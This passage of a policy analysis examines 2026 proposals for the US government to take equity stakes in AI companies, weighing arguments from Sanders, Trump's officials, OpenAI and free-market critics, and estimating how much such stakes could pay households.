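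Mueller thought the dispute would make any meeting about shares more tense. She also suggested that the controls could become a "stepping stone" to public equity if Trump decided to use force instead of persuasion. Her suspicion was reasonable, because a company that needs permission to serve foreign customers has a strong incentive to offer the government something, and Lutnick, who was handling the controls, had already negotiated stakes in other industries.

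As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic did not give the government a stake in exchange for lifting the controls. The Commerce Department lifted them on July 1, less than three weeks after imposing them. A few days later, PYMNTS published *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), whose headline contradicts the idea of a trade. The episode showed every AI company how quickly the administration could restrict its sales. Some executives might conclude that they should have the government as a friendly shareholder, and others that it already had enough power over them.

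### From July to December

Trump sounded less interested as the year went on. On July 2, the day the Financial Times published OpenAI's offer, CNBC asked him whether the company might really give the government 5% and whether he wanted other companies to do the same. He talked about Intel and answered neither question, though he had an obvious opportunity to welcome the offer.

In an interview with TIME on September 28, published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies. When TIME asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to Stan (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. This was a retreat from June, when he said he was already talking to all the companies, although he may have answered without much thought.

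Trump again cited the profit on the Intel stake, which he now put at about $60 billion, and the government's cut of some of Nvidia's chip sales. Unlike a stake, the cut brings in cash whenever Nvidia makes the sales it covers, but it gives the government no shares and no gain when the share price rises. Trump did not say which arrangement he would prefer for AI companies. He had dinner with Amodei the night before the interview and spoke warmly of him, but there is no sign that they discussed shares.

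The day after the interview, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The commitments that Reuters described on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, concern safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. Reports of the accord do not mention a public stake, an AI dividend or a contribution to Trump Accounts, although several of the companies Trump had talked about in June signed it.

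Trump's "I might" kept the argument going. On November 1, the conservative magazine The New American published *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), which opposed government stakes because they would concentrate more power in Washington.

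## The case against any government ownership of AI companies

On June 5, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, used X to attack Sanders's demand for half of the AI companies' stock. Sacks, a technology investor, still chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A few hours later, Trump told reporters that "pieces" of the companies could go to the public. Sacks's main objection applies to any plan that makes the government an owner of AI, including the small donated stake that Trump's officials were discussing.

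Sacks admitted that Sanders's plan appealed to people, even conservatives, and blamed AI companies' executives for its appeal. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had repeatedly warned of massive job losses, and were retracting the warnings as their IPOs approached. "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax," Sacks wrote (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He thought the warnings were wrong and that the data did not support them (ANI, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Government AI Control Could Create 'CCP-Style Social Credit System'*). In July, about 200 economists and computer scientists, including 16 Nobel laureates, also warned of disruption from AI (Fortune, 2026).

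### Power over information

Sacks stopped short of supporting the tax because he feared what he called "corporate-government fusion". Many conservatives already oppose a central bank digital currency, electronic money that could let officials monitor or block what people buy. Sacks thought they should worry even more about a "Central Government AI". Officials can get posts removed by pressuring a social media company, but controlling a chatbot could let them influence its answers. "AI won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality," he wrote. He imagined a government using AI to rewrite history, watch its citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He compared this to China's social credit system, a loose collection of official blacklists and ratings.

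This argument works only if shares would give officials power they lack now, which depends on the terms. Sanders's bill would give them such power, because the commission's directors would help choose executives and could see far more of a company's internal records than ordinary shareholders can. The commission's five goals include public safety but not political neutrality, and a president's appointees could easily decide that a chatbot's answers about an election were a matter of public safety. A passive 5% stake would give officials almost none of this power.

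Officials can also put heavy pressure on an AI company without owning any of it. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not change its product. Huddleston and DeHaven ask how much worse the dispute might have been if the government had been a major shareholder. They also worry that officials could use a stake to obtain users' data. But shareholders normally have no right to read customers' conversations, and Congress could forbid the commission's directors to pass them on.

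Supporters of public stakes, including Sanders, reply that a few billionaires already have this power over information. Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research group, make the fullest version of this argument in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). They point out that voters cannot elect OpenAI's board or decide whether a model should prioritize user engagement over accuracy.

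That is a good reason to distrust private control, but it does not show that a government would be safer. Wilkins and Tucker admit that a MAGA government might push boards to enrich the president's family. They propose that Congress oversee how officials vote the public's shares, but this would be a weak safeguard when the president's party controls Congress.

### Political direction of products

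The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, argues in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* that "government participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction". It fears that AI will end up "aligned with political power", and is almost as hostile to OpenAI's April paper as to Sanders.

"Inevitably" is too strong, since the government's Intel stake is nearly passive. Its golden share in U.S. Steel brings it no profits, but Wilkins and Tucker report that within months the Trump administration forced the company to reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois. The rights attached to a stake therefore seem to matter more than the share of profits. Wilkins and Tucker count the reopening as a success because the plant employs unionized steelworkers, while a free-market critic would see a politician overruling managers about where to make steel.

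The best American precedent for a large stake is the 2009 rescue of the car industry, when the Treasury became the controlling shareholder of General Motors and took a smaller stake in Chrysler. *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) describes how politicians lobbied both companies over which dealerships and factories to close. GM postponed closing a parts warehouse in Massachusetts after a call from the local congressman, Barney Frank. An AI company with the government on its board could expect similar calls about where to build data centers, and perhaps about what its models tell voters.

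A small stake can also bring influence if it comes with a board seat. In 2021 a company backed by Chinese state bodies took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The seat may have added little, because Chinese officials could already give ByteDance orders, but the example is a reason to judge a proposal for a 5% stake by its terms as well as its size.

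The libertarian magazine Reason objects to letting the public's directors put the commission's five goals ahead of profit. Its article *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* argues that a company run that way "can hardly expect to remain profitable". (The $1,000 in the headline is Sanders's estimate for a year, not a month.) Financial solvency is also one of the directors' goals, so they would have a reason to avoid ruining the company. But Reason is right that the fund's two purposes conflict. Each time the directors gave up $100 million of profit for another goal, the public would lose about $50 million through its half of the company.

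### Picking winners

Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996. They cite a March 1998 Fortune headline, "How Yahoo Won the Search Wars", which appeared six months before Google was founded. If the government had owned part of Yahoo, it could have lost money on the shares and would have had a reason to protect Yahoo from Google.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable* that he did not want the government to be "tied in equity-wise with one company" and then find that another had a better product. In the same article, Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said the Defense Department's existing stakes made other companies feel they could never win its contracts. *AI*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a center-right research group, raises a similar concern about private customers, who might choose an AI tool because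 of its maker's ties to the White House rather than its quality.

Sanders's bill largely avoids the problem of choosing a company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) noted that the bill would apply to any company above its revenue threshold. A similar law in the 1990s would therefore have given the public half of Yahoo and later half of Google. OpenAI also wanted every leading developer to give the same percentage. The objection is much stronger against a deal with OpenAI alone, which was the only company known to be offering shares.

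Equal stakes, however, increase the risk that AI companies will compete less with one another. American antitrust law bars the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies. If the government owned half of every AI company, it could comply by appointing a different person to each board, but they would all represent the same owner. The American Action Forum expects these directors to manage the industry as a whole instead of helping each company beat its rivals.

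Economists disagree about how much harm it does when competing companies share an owner. In a 2018 study of American airlines, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found that fares were 3% to 7% higher because large investment funds owned shares in competing airlines, but later researchers disputed the result. Those funds owned much less than half of each airline, so a government that owned half of every AI company would have more power to weaken competition.

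### Investment

Reason argues that Sanders's $7 trillion estimate relies on current valuations, which his bill would probably lower. A company's total value would fall if investors expected it to earn less or became less willing to finance it, although dilution alone would not have this effect.

Investors would have good reason to hesitate. Suppose a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $2 billion and otherwise fails. A 10% stake in it is worth $20 million on average. If success would take the start-up over Sanders's threshold, that stake would shrink to 5%, worth $10 million on average. An investor who would have paid $15 million for the stake would now refuse.

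The first payment by today's large companies would fall on investments already made, as supporters of a one-time tax can point out, and OpenAI's investors cannot take back money the company has spent. But the bill would also tax every company that crossed the threshold later, so people deciding whether to finance new start-ups would take the tax into account.

The follow-on tax could also stop large companies from making profitable investments. For example, suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the fund owns half of it. The company sells $1 billion of new shares and builds a data center worth $1.5 billion, which raises its value to $101.5 billion. The fund still owns half, now worth $50.75 billion, and the new investors own $1 billion. That leaves the old owners with $49.75 billion, a loss of $250 million. The data center would have to be worth $2 billion, twice its cost, for them to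 break even. The company could avoid this by using loans or past profits instead, but young companies often have little profit and cannot borrow cheaply.

A voluntary 5% gift would do far less damage. It would reduce the start-up investor's $20 million stake to $19 million, and only if someone asked the start-up to take part. The larger danger is that investors would expect the government to seek more later.

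SpaceX's very successful IPO in June is only weak evidence against these fears. It came within weeks of Sanders's announcement, and his bill would cover the company's AI business, but investors probably thought the bill had no chance of passing. They might react differently to a law.

Some opponents expect companies to move abroad, and the bill would not stop founders from starting new ones there. Leaving would still have drawbacks, since the United States has many of the best researchers, the largest investors and a huge number of customers. A founder might accept those drawbacks to avoid giving up half of a company, but probably not to avoid giving up 5%.

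### Competition with China

Huddleston and DeHaven think the United States would weaken its position against China if it made its leading companies depend on "federal permission and boardroom influence". They quote Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, who credits American leadership in technology to private entrepreneurs and openness to new ideas. A harsher opinion piece, Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026), predicts a "national security catastrophe". A public body with directors at every leading AI company would be an attractive target for foreign spies, but the companies are already targets, and the government keeps other valuable secrets.

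China is an awkward example for opponents of state ownership because its government owns much more of the economy than Washington does, yet American officials treat the country as their most serious rival in AI. Opponents can fairly answer that most of China's best-known AI developers are private companies. Wilkins and Tucker point out that nearly every country in Europe and Asia has some version of public shareholding, including democracies whose governments own parts of Volkswagen and Renault. Sacks feared that America could win the AI race with China and still end up with a Chinese style of government.

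### How partly state-owned companies perform

Much of the economic research on government shareholders supports the critics. Boardman and Vining (1989) compared the largest industrial companies outside the United States and found that those with both state and private owners performed substantially worse than similar private companies, and often no better than fully state-owned ones. But the causes are hard to separate, because governments often take over companies that are already in trouble.

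Sovereign wealth funds are a closer comparison to the American proposals. In *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson examined what happened when such funds bought shares in listed companies. Share prices rose at the announcement, but by less than when comparable private investors bought in, and over the next three years sales growth and the return on the companies' assets fell. The discount was larger when a fund took board seats, or when one under strict government control bought a bigger stake. These findings support the case against Sanders's plan much more strongly than the case against a passive 5% stake.

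Other evidence is more favorable to mixed ownership. Gupta (2005) found that profits and productivity rose at Indian state companies after the government sold minority stakes to private investors. This suggests that private shareholders can improve a company even when the state keeps control, but it does not show that giving the state a stake in a private company would help.

Wilkins and Tucker rely on individual cases, several of which are weak evidence for a 50% stake. Norway's fund has used its votes to limit executives' pay and promote the hiring of women, but it usually owns only 1% or 2% of a company, so other shareholders can outvote it. Wilkins and Tucker also cite the government's Intel stake, which they say is worth five times what it paid. Officials bought at a good time, but they largely left Intel's managers alone, so the gain doesn't show that they can run a company well.

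None of these companies closely resembles OpenAI or Anthropic. A carmaker's factories or an oil company's wells stay where they are when a politician joins the board, but an AI developer depends heavily on researchers who can resign and investors who keep putting in money. Political interference might therefore hurt an AI developer faster than it hurts a carmaker. On the other hand, the older studies include many declining companies that governments kept open to save jobs, while the leading AI companies are growing very quickly.

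### Why opponents reject even 5%

The evidence against a small passive stake is thin, so opponents mostly warn about what it might lead to. DeHaven argues in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that once Washington demands ownership of private companies, "the principle has already been conceded", and the parties can argue only about who uses the power. In 2022 Sanders and Warren tried to amend the CHIPS Act so that companies receiving its subsidies would have to give the government shares, warrants or senior debt. They failed, but in 2025 Trump used grants under the same law to obtain a government stake in Intel. DeHaven expects Democrats to cite Trump's deals when they want stakes in housing or health care.

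Wilkins and Tucker make almost the same prediction and welcome it. Their model is the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender that President Hoover's administration created in 1932 and Franklin Roosevelt greatly expanded. They think a progressive president could likewise build on Trump's stakes. Opponents of large-scale public ownership have good reason to worry when its supporters say a small stake could lead to it. Still, governments sometimes give up their stakes, as the Treasury did when it sold its last GM shares in 2013.

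Huddleston and DeHaven would spread AI's wealth through private ownership rather than government ownership. They were answering Vice President Vance, who had said that America would get communism if all the new wealth went to one group of people. But they do not explain how families without savings would buy shares.

### The doubts of Republican senators

At least a dozen Republican offices in the House and Senate opposed Trump's idea, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. That is a small fraction of the Republicans in Congress, though one aide predicted nearly unanimous opposition. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology, said the government should not hold equity in private companies. Bernie Moreno of Ohio was the only Republican in the article who kept an open mind. He wanted more details about the AI plan,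 but called the Intel deal "brilliant" because taxpayers got shares for money that Biden would have given away.

Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Mueller the proposal was a "head-scratcher" and said, "It starts out with my nose wrinkled." She seemed suspicious of it rather than committed to voting no.

Josh Hawley disliked the idea of "big government owning Big Tech" and preferred to break the companies up, but he told Chalfant that he was "a little bit warmer" to a sovereign wealth fund. A fund that held AI shares would also make the government an owner, and Hawley did not explain how the two would differ. He may have meant a fund that took passive stakes or invested more widely.

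John Kennedy of Louisiana is harder to place. Mueller listed him among the doubters because he said of AI company leaders at a Senate hearing, "I trust them like I trust the rest-stop bathroom." Someone who distrusts the executives that much could equally want the public to have votes on their boards. In September he complained on television that AI's developers were "terrible marketers" who had promoted their technology by telling people everybody would lose their jobs to it, according to Grabien's *Sen. John Kennedy*. Sacks had made much the same complaint in June.

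## Whether the public is owed a share

Opponents mostly argue that public ownership would do harm. Even if it were harmless, supporters would have to explain why the public should get shares in companies that other people founded and paid for. They give four reasons: companies trained AI on humanity's work, AI may take people's jobs, taxpayers have supported the industry, and everyone bears its risks. Trump's officials have relied mainly on taxpayers' support, while Sanders relies on the other three.

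The reasons would justify quite different policies, and none leads to exactly 50% or 5%. The table shows which policy each reason would support if its premises were true.

| Reason | Size of stake | Votes or money | Chipmakers | People outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective knowledge | Some share, but no particular figure | Money | Hardly | Owed most of it |
| Lost wages | A small part of every company, growing as wages shrink | Money | Included, like everyone else | Owed a share if they lose work |
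| Public support | In proportion to the support | Money, plus any votes the government negotiates | Included if they took subsidies | Owed nothing |
| Risk | Enough for control, or a veto without shares | Votes | Included | Owed a say |

### Humanity's collective knowledge

Sanders most often argues that AI gets its economic value from the writing, art, code and research of many generations, and that the companies used this material mostly without permission or payment. He then applies a principle he stated in his opinion piece: "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth."

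Some of his opponents accept the first step of his argument. Sanders quotes Altman as saying that AI models learned from our "collective experience, knowledge" and the "learnings of humanity". David Sacks apparently agrees that companies trained their models on "all of humanity's collective knowledge". In the same remarks, he called Sanders's plan "a straight-up taking of property" but said he could support a more voluntary way for the public to take part. The quotation comes from Rude Vulture, a minor website, and may not be accurate. If it is accurate, Sacks was less hostile to a donated stake than his June 5 post suggests.

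Text alone does not make a valuable model. Thousands of companies and universities could get much of the same text, but only a few built leading models, which also required chips, researchers and a lot of money. A model would be worthless if the text or any of these other inputs were missing, so the value lost by removing the public's contribution cannot determine the public's share. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the gains equally among contributors who are all indispensable. If humanity and the company are the only two, humanity gets half, which matches Sanders's figure. If investors, researchers and chip designers count separately, humanity gets a quarter. Sanders offers no such calculation, and his staff defended 50% as the amount needed for decision-making power.

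He also compares this knowledge to oil. Norway and Alaska had oil money to save because their governments had the right to charge companies for drilling, but no government owns the world's books. Discussing Sanders's plan in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026) pointed out that sovereign wealth funds normally invest a state's surplus revenue.

Oil also runs out, so Norway saves the money from selling it to leave later generations something in its place. Training a model on a novel doesn't use the novel up. Readers lose nothing, which weakens the case for compensation, but the public could still be owed a share of the gains, since musicians charge for songs even though songs never wear out.

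A harder problem for Sanders is that nearly every business draws on common knowledge. Drug companies use centuries of chemistry, but hardly anyone concludes that the public owns half of them. Sanders could answer that AI companies copied an enormous part of what people have written and now sell a product that competes with the writers. That difference is real, but it gives the writers a better claim than the general public has.

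His bill conflates these claimants. Its findings describe the companies as having "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. (The number was "millions" in Sanders's opinion piece and "tens of millions" in his office's June 18 press release.) Theft would entitle the writers to damages, whereas a common inheritance would entitle everyone to a share. The bill includes both arguments but would pay only the general public.

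The fund would not settle the writers' claims either. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The public would have borne half that cost if it had owned half of Anthropic. The settlement was less than 0.2% of Anthropic's June 2026 valuation, although it covered only piracy. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal.

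The appeal to humanity creates another difficulty, because the bill would spend the money on people in the United States, who are about 4% of the world's population. If humanity is owed half of the companies and everyone has an equal claim, Americans are owed about 2%. Weighting claims by how much text each country contributed would raise their share, since so much of the training material is in English, but people in Britain, India and Nigeria wrote some of the English text.

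It is also hard to justify taking half of Nvidia's AI business on these grounds. Nvidia did not use anyone's novels to make its chips, although many of its customers use the chips to train models on novels. And contributing knowledge supports a claim to money, much like a royalty, rather than control. A farmer who lets an oil company drill on her land gets a percentage of the sales but normally gets no vote on who runs the company.

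### Lost wages and the social dividend

The British economist James Meade, who later won a Nobel prize, set out the argument from lost wages in lectures in Stockholm in 1964. He reasoned that if automation greatly reduces the share of income that goes to wages, property owners will get most of the rest. Few people own much property, so most will fall behind unless ownership spreads.

Meade's *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964) starts from the difference between what the average worker produces and what one more worker would add. Suppose ten people run an automated warehouse that earns $10 million a year after all costs except wages. That is $1 million per worker, but if an eleventh worker would add only $30,000, no employer will pay more than that to hire one. If competition for jobs holds everyone's wage at that level, the ten workers get $300,000 between them and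 the owners get $9.7 million.

Meade then estimated what this could do to a whole country. In Britain in 1959, the richest 5% received about 66% of all income from property but only 17% of earnings. If *q* is the fraction of total income that people earn by working, the richest 5% receive this percentage of the total:

66 × (1 − *q*) + 17 × *q*

With *q* at 85%, roughly Meade's estimate for Britain, they got 24% of all income. If automation reduced *q* to 75%, they would get 29%, even if property and earnings were each divided as before. At 50%, they would get more than 41%. Meade called the extreme case a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", in which a few owners lived off automated industries and a badly paid majority worked as their butlers and kitchen maids.

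Meade considered more familiar remedies before turning to ownership. A high minimum wage would help people who kept their jobs, but employers would hire fewer workers. Taxing the rich to pay for benefits would work better, but a large redistribution would need tax rates high enough to discourage work and investment. It would also leave property as unequal as before. Meade thought unequal property mattered even if incomes were equal, because someone with savings can turn down a bad job or stand up to an official.

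This is a good answer to critics who would simply tax AI companies. But it is a better argument for assets that people hold in their own names, such as Trump Accounts or Anthropic's proposed capital accounts, than for a fund under a government commission.

Meade also wanted the state to own property and pay the income to citizens as a "social dividend". Van Trier (2018), in *From James Meade’s ‘Social Dividend’ to ‘State Bonus’*, traces the term in his work to a paper Meade wrote for the Labour Party in 1935. There Meade insisted that the state acquire the property free of debt, partly through taxes on capital. Otherwise the income would go to the former owners as interest. Sanders's tax in shares would meet this condition, since the government would not borrow to get them. By 1936 Meade was describing an equal payment to everyone, and he still supported one in 1989.

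Meade disagreed with Sanders about control. He generally opposed having the state buy and manage companies, according to openDemocracy. He preferred a state fund with investments across the economy, which he called "Topsy Turvy Nationalization". Ordinary nationalization in Britain had left the state managing an industry and in debt to its old owners, but Meade wanted the state to receive income from companies without managing them. His later paper, *Full Employment, New Technologies and the Distribution of Income* (1984), explains why this income mattered so much to him. He wanted pay set at levels that created jobs, which people would accept only if they had another source of income, and he feared that new technology could make the problem worse.

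This argument applies to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. When a bank automates its call center, much of the saving may go to the bank's shareholders, or to its customers if competition forces prices down. Competition could also keep OpenAI's profits low while its products eliminated jobs, in which case a half stake in OpenAI would pay the public very little just when people needed the money. Owning a small part of every company, as OpenAI's April paper came close to suggesting, would be much safer.

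The economist Richard Freeman argued in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* that workers need to own part of the machines and software that replace them. He suggested, among other things, that they own shares in their employer. That would give the call center's staff part of the bank's saving, but if the bank failed, they would lose both their jobs and their investment. Call center workers in Manila could also lose their jobs to American models, and neither Sanders's fund nor Trump Accounts would pay them anything.

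### Whether AI is taking jobs

The best American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Using its data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through June 2026 and found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Total employment at the companies in their sample had risen about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

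Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% between 2022 and June 2026 in the more exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, and grew about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

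Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of it began before ChatGPT. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo was still asking "where is the AI jobs crisis?" in June, according to Fortune (2026).

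Interest rates are a weak explanation for why the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, because rates had peaked long before. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, also cites research that found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in Britain. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

Economists disagree more about the future. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that in a June Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, half expected no net change in jobs because of AI, five expected losses and three expected growth. The July statement by about 200 economists and AI researchers, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced, warned only that large-scale job losses were possible. It called for new "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" (Fortune, 2026), wording broad enough that OpenAI's finance chief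 and an Anthropic co-founder signed the statement. Anton Korinek, one of its organizers, said it was "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next" (Lichtenberg, *‘We are driving in the fog’*, 2026).

The evidence so far supports helping a fairly small group of young workers more than it supports paying everyone an equal dividend. Of the plans, Anthropic's proposed accounts come closest to this because they would give priority to workers exposed to AI.

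Some supporters of Sanders avoid the dispute by appealing to the executives' own predictions. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued that executives who expect their products to devastate people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. This argument is effective against Altman and Amodei, though both had begun to retract their warnings by June. It is much weaker against a pension fund that owns shares and made no such prediction.

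### The windfall clause

If nobody knows how much AI will disrupt the economy, companies could promise to pay only if they become enormously rich. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested this, according to the online reference entry *Windfall clause*, and researchers at Oxford developed it in detail. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extreme profits. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its band. They offered these rates as an illustration:

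| Company's annual profit, as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would give away about $488 billion, or almost 10% of its profit, if the economy were the size the OECD forecast. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profit was about 0.06% of world output. Even a company that earned a tenth of world output would give away only 18%. Sanders would take half the shares from the start, whether or not the company ever made a profit.

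The windfall clause would cover companies that build or use extremely profitable AI, so a chipmaker would not qualify just by selling chips. It would give the public money but no voting rights. The money could go to people anywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this important because taxes mainly benefit the country that collects them, and automation could take away poorer countries' advantage in cheap labor. The clause therefore fits Sanders's claim that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity" better than his own bill does.

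It also resembles Altman's 5% offer in some ways. O'Keefe and colleagues told companies that signing could win public goodwill and reduce the risk of heavy taxes or expropriation. OpenAI was one of several organizations that funded their research.

A promise to share windfall profits costs a company the most when the company is most powerful. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and promised any excess to its nonprofit. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, before any investor had reached it. A future windfall clause would need to be much harder to change.

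### What taxpayers have put in

Trump and Lutnick reason more like investors, arguing that when the government helps a company with public money, it should get part of the gains. Wilkins and Tucker note that Lutnick defended the Intel stake by promising taxpayers a better return than "just giving grants away".

This reasoning has the advantage that it can be used to calculate the size of the share, because an investor's stake depends on how much it pays and what the company is worth. The government got about a tenth of Intel for $8.9 billion. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, an investor would have to pay about $45 billion for a 5% stake in new shares, and $852 billion for a 50% stake. OpenAI has received no federal grant close to either amount.

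Supporters can also point to less direct help, such as public funding for much of the university research behind modern AI and export controls on advanced chips that hold back Chinese competitors. But the government funded that research without asking for shares, and a donor cannot normally demand stock years later in return for a gift. The government also already gets a return through the 21% tax on corporate profits, although a company that loses money pays none of it. The case is much better for future help. Officials could reasonably ask for shares in exchange for a federal loan or public land for a data center.

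Chipmakers fit this argument best, since the CHIPS Act promised several of them billions of dollars, but officials did not apply it consistently. In August 2025 they reportedly decided not to ask TSMC and Micron for shares because both were increasing their investments in America. Many investors also bargain for voting rights, but Trump largely gave these up at Intel. Under this argument, people in other countries have no claim because they did not pay for the support.

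### Bearing the risks

Sanders's remaining argument is that AI companies make decisions that could badly harm people who never agreed to the risk, and that those people should have a say in the decisions. Voting shares would give them one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that the public deserved "both a voice and a material stake", though he left open whether shares were the right way to provide them.

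The companies can hardly deny the risk. Nolan reported that in June Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could slow AI development when necessary. It is reasonable for people in danger to have a say, but people who live near a nuclear power plant get theirs mainly through laws and safety inspectors, without being given half of the plant. A supporter of shares could answer that a director hears about a dangerous project long before an inspector does. That is a good reason for a public seat on the board, but Congress could require one without taking any stock.

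If shares are the method, the public needs enough of them to control the company. A passive 5% stake would not address worries about an unsafe model, but a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel might. As with Bannon's plan, a financial interest might even make the public less willing to accept a product delay.

Taking voting shares in Nvidia makes more sense here than as payment for humanity's books, because limiting the supply of advanced chips could slow many AI developers at once. But a dangerous model released in California could also harm people in Brazil, who would have no vote on Sanders's commission. The international organization that Altman and Pachocki suggested could give them a say without owning any shares.

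## How much money a stake could pay to households

Sanders's fund could pay each American about $1,000 a year if the companies it held stakes in kept their June value and the fund could find $350 billion a year in cash. A 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $6 a year, calculated the same way. Either payment would be difficult to fund because most of the companies that build leading AI models still lose money.

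### From a stake to a yearly payment

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion. Divided among about 340 million people, that comes to $1,029 each, or about $4,100 for a family of four, if Congress spends all of the money on direct payments. The Senate bill also lists health care, education, housing and the environment as possible uses, and any spending on those would reduce the payments.

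The shares OpenAI offered were worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. If the government sold them immediately and divided the money, each person would get one payment of $125. If it kept them and paid out 5% of their value every year, it would distribute $2.1 billion a year, or $25 for a family of four.

The table applies the same 5% payout to larger stakes. It uses the March valuation for OpenAI, which has no market price yet. For Anthropic and SpaceX, it uses their values on November 19, the day of Anthropic's IPO. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives these as about $1.75 trillion for Anthropic and $1.95 trillion for SpaceX. SpaceX's value includes its rocket and satellite businesses.

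| Public stake | Value of the stake | Yearly payout at 5% | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of every company behind Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $2.3 trillion | $114 billion | $335 |
| 5% of every company behind Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $228 billion | $11 billion | $33 |
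| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

A 5% payout is also fairly generous. Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of its fund in a normal year, which is roughly what it expects the investments to earn after inflation. At a 3% payout, Sanders's payment would be $618.

Anthropic has since set aside 5% of its shares, as large a stake as OpenAI offered, for a new Public Benefit Fund, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares would be worth about $75 billion at the IPO price, or $220 for each American, but the article describes the money as philanthropy and doesn't mention payments to households.

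### The companies behind the $7 trillion

Sanders's press release and the U.S. Senate bill's summary give the $7 trillion estimate without listing the companies in it, but June prices allow a rough reconstruction. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were together worth about $3.6 trillion, a quarter of the $14 trillion that the estimate implies. Nvidia was probably worth around $5 trillion, since Sanders and Schneier wrote that month about its growth from its "first $5tn" to its next. That leaves about $5.4 trillion for other chipmakers and for the AI businesses of companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

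On these figures, about $265 of each person's $1,029 would come from the three AI developers, $370 from Nvidia and $395 from the other companies. Sanders's $1,000 depends more on companies that sell chips and computing power than on the AI developers and social media companies whose leaders he usually talks about. If Congress narrowed the bill to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the payment would fall by about three-quarters at June prices.

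The last $5.4 trillion is the least certain part, because the AI businesses of large technology companies are hard to separate from their other businesses. Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion in November and Alphabet $4 trillion in January. Counting both in full, along with Nvidia and the three developers, would already give more than $16 trillion, so Sanders's staff must have counted only parts of the large companies or left some out. Adding up market values can also count the same wealth twice, since Microsoft's share price includes the value of its large stake in OpenAI.

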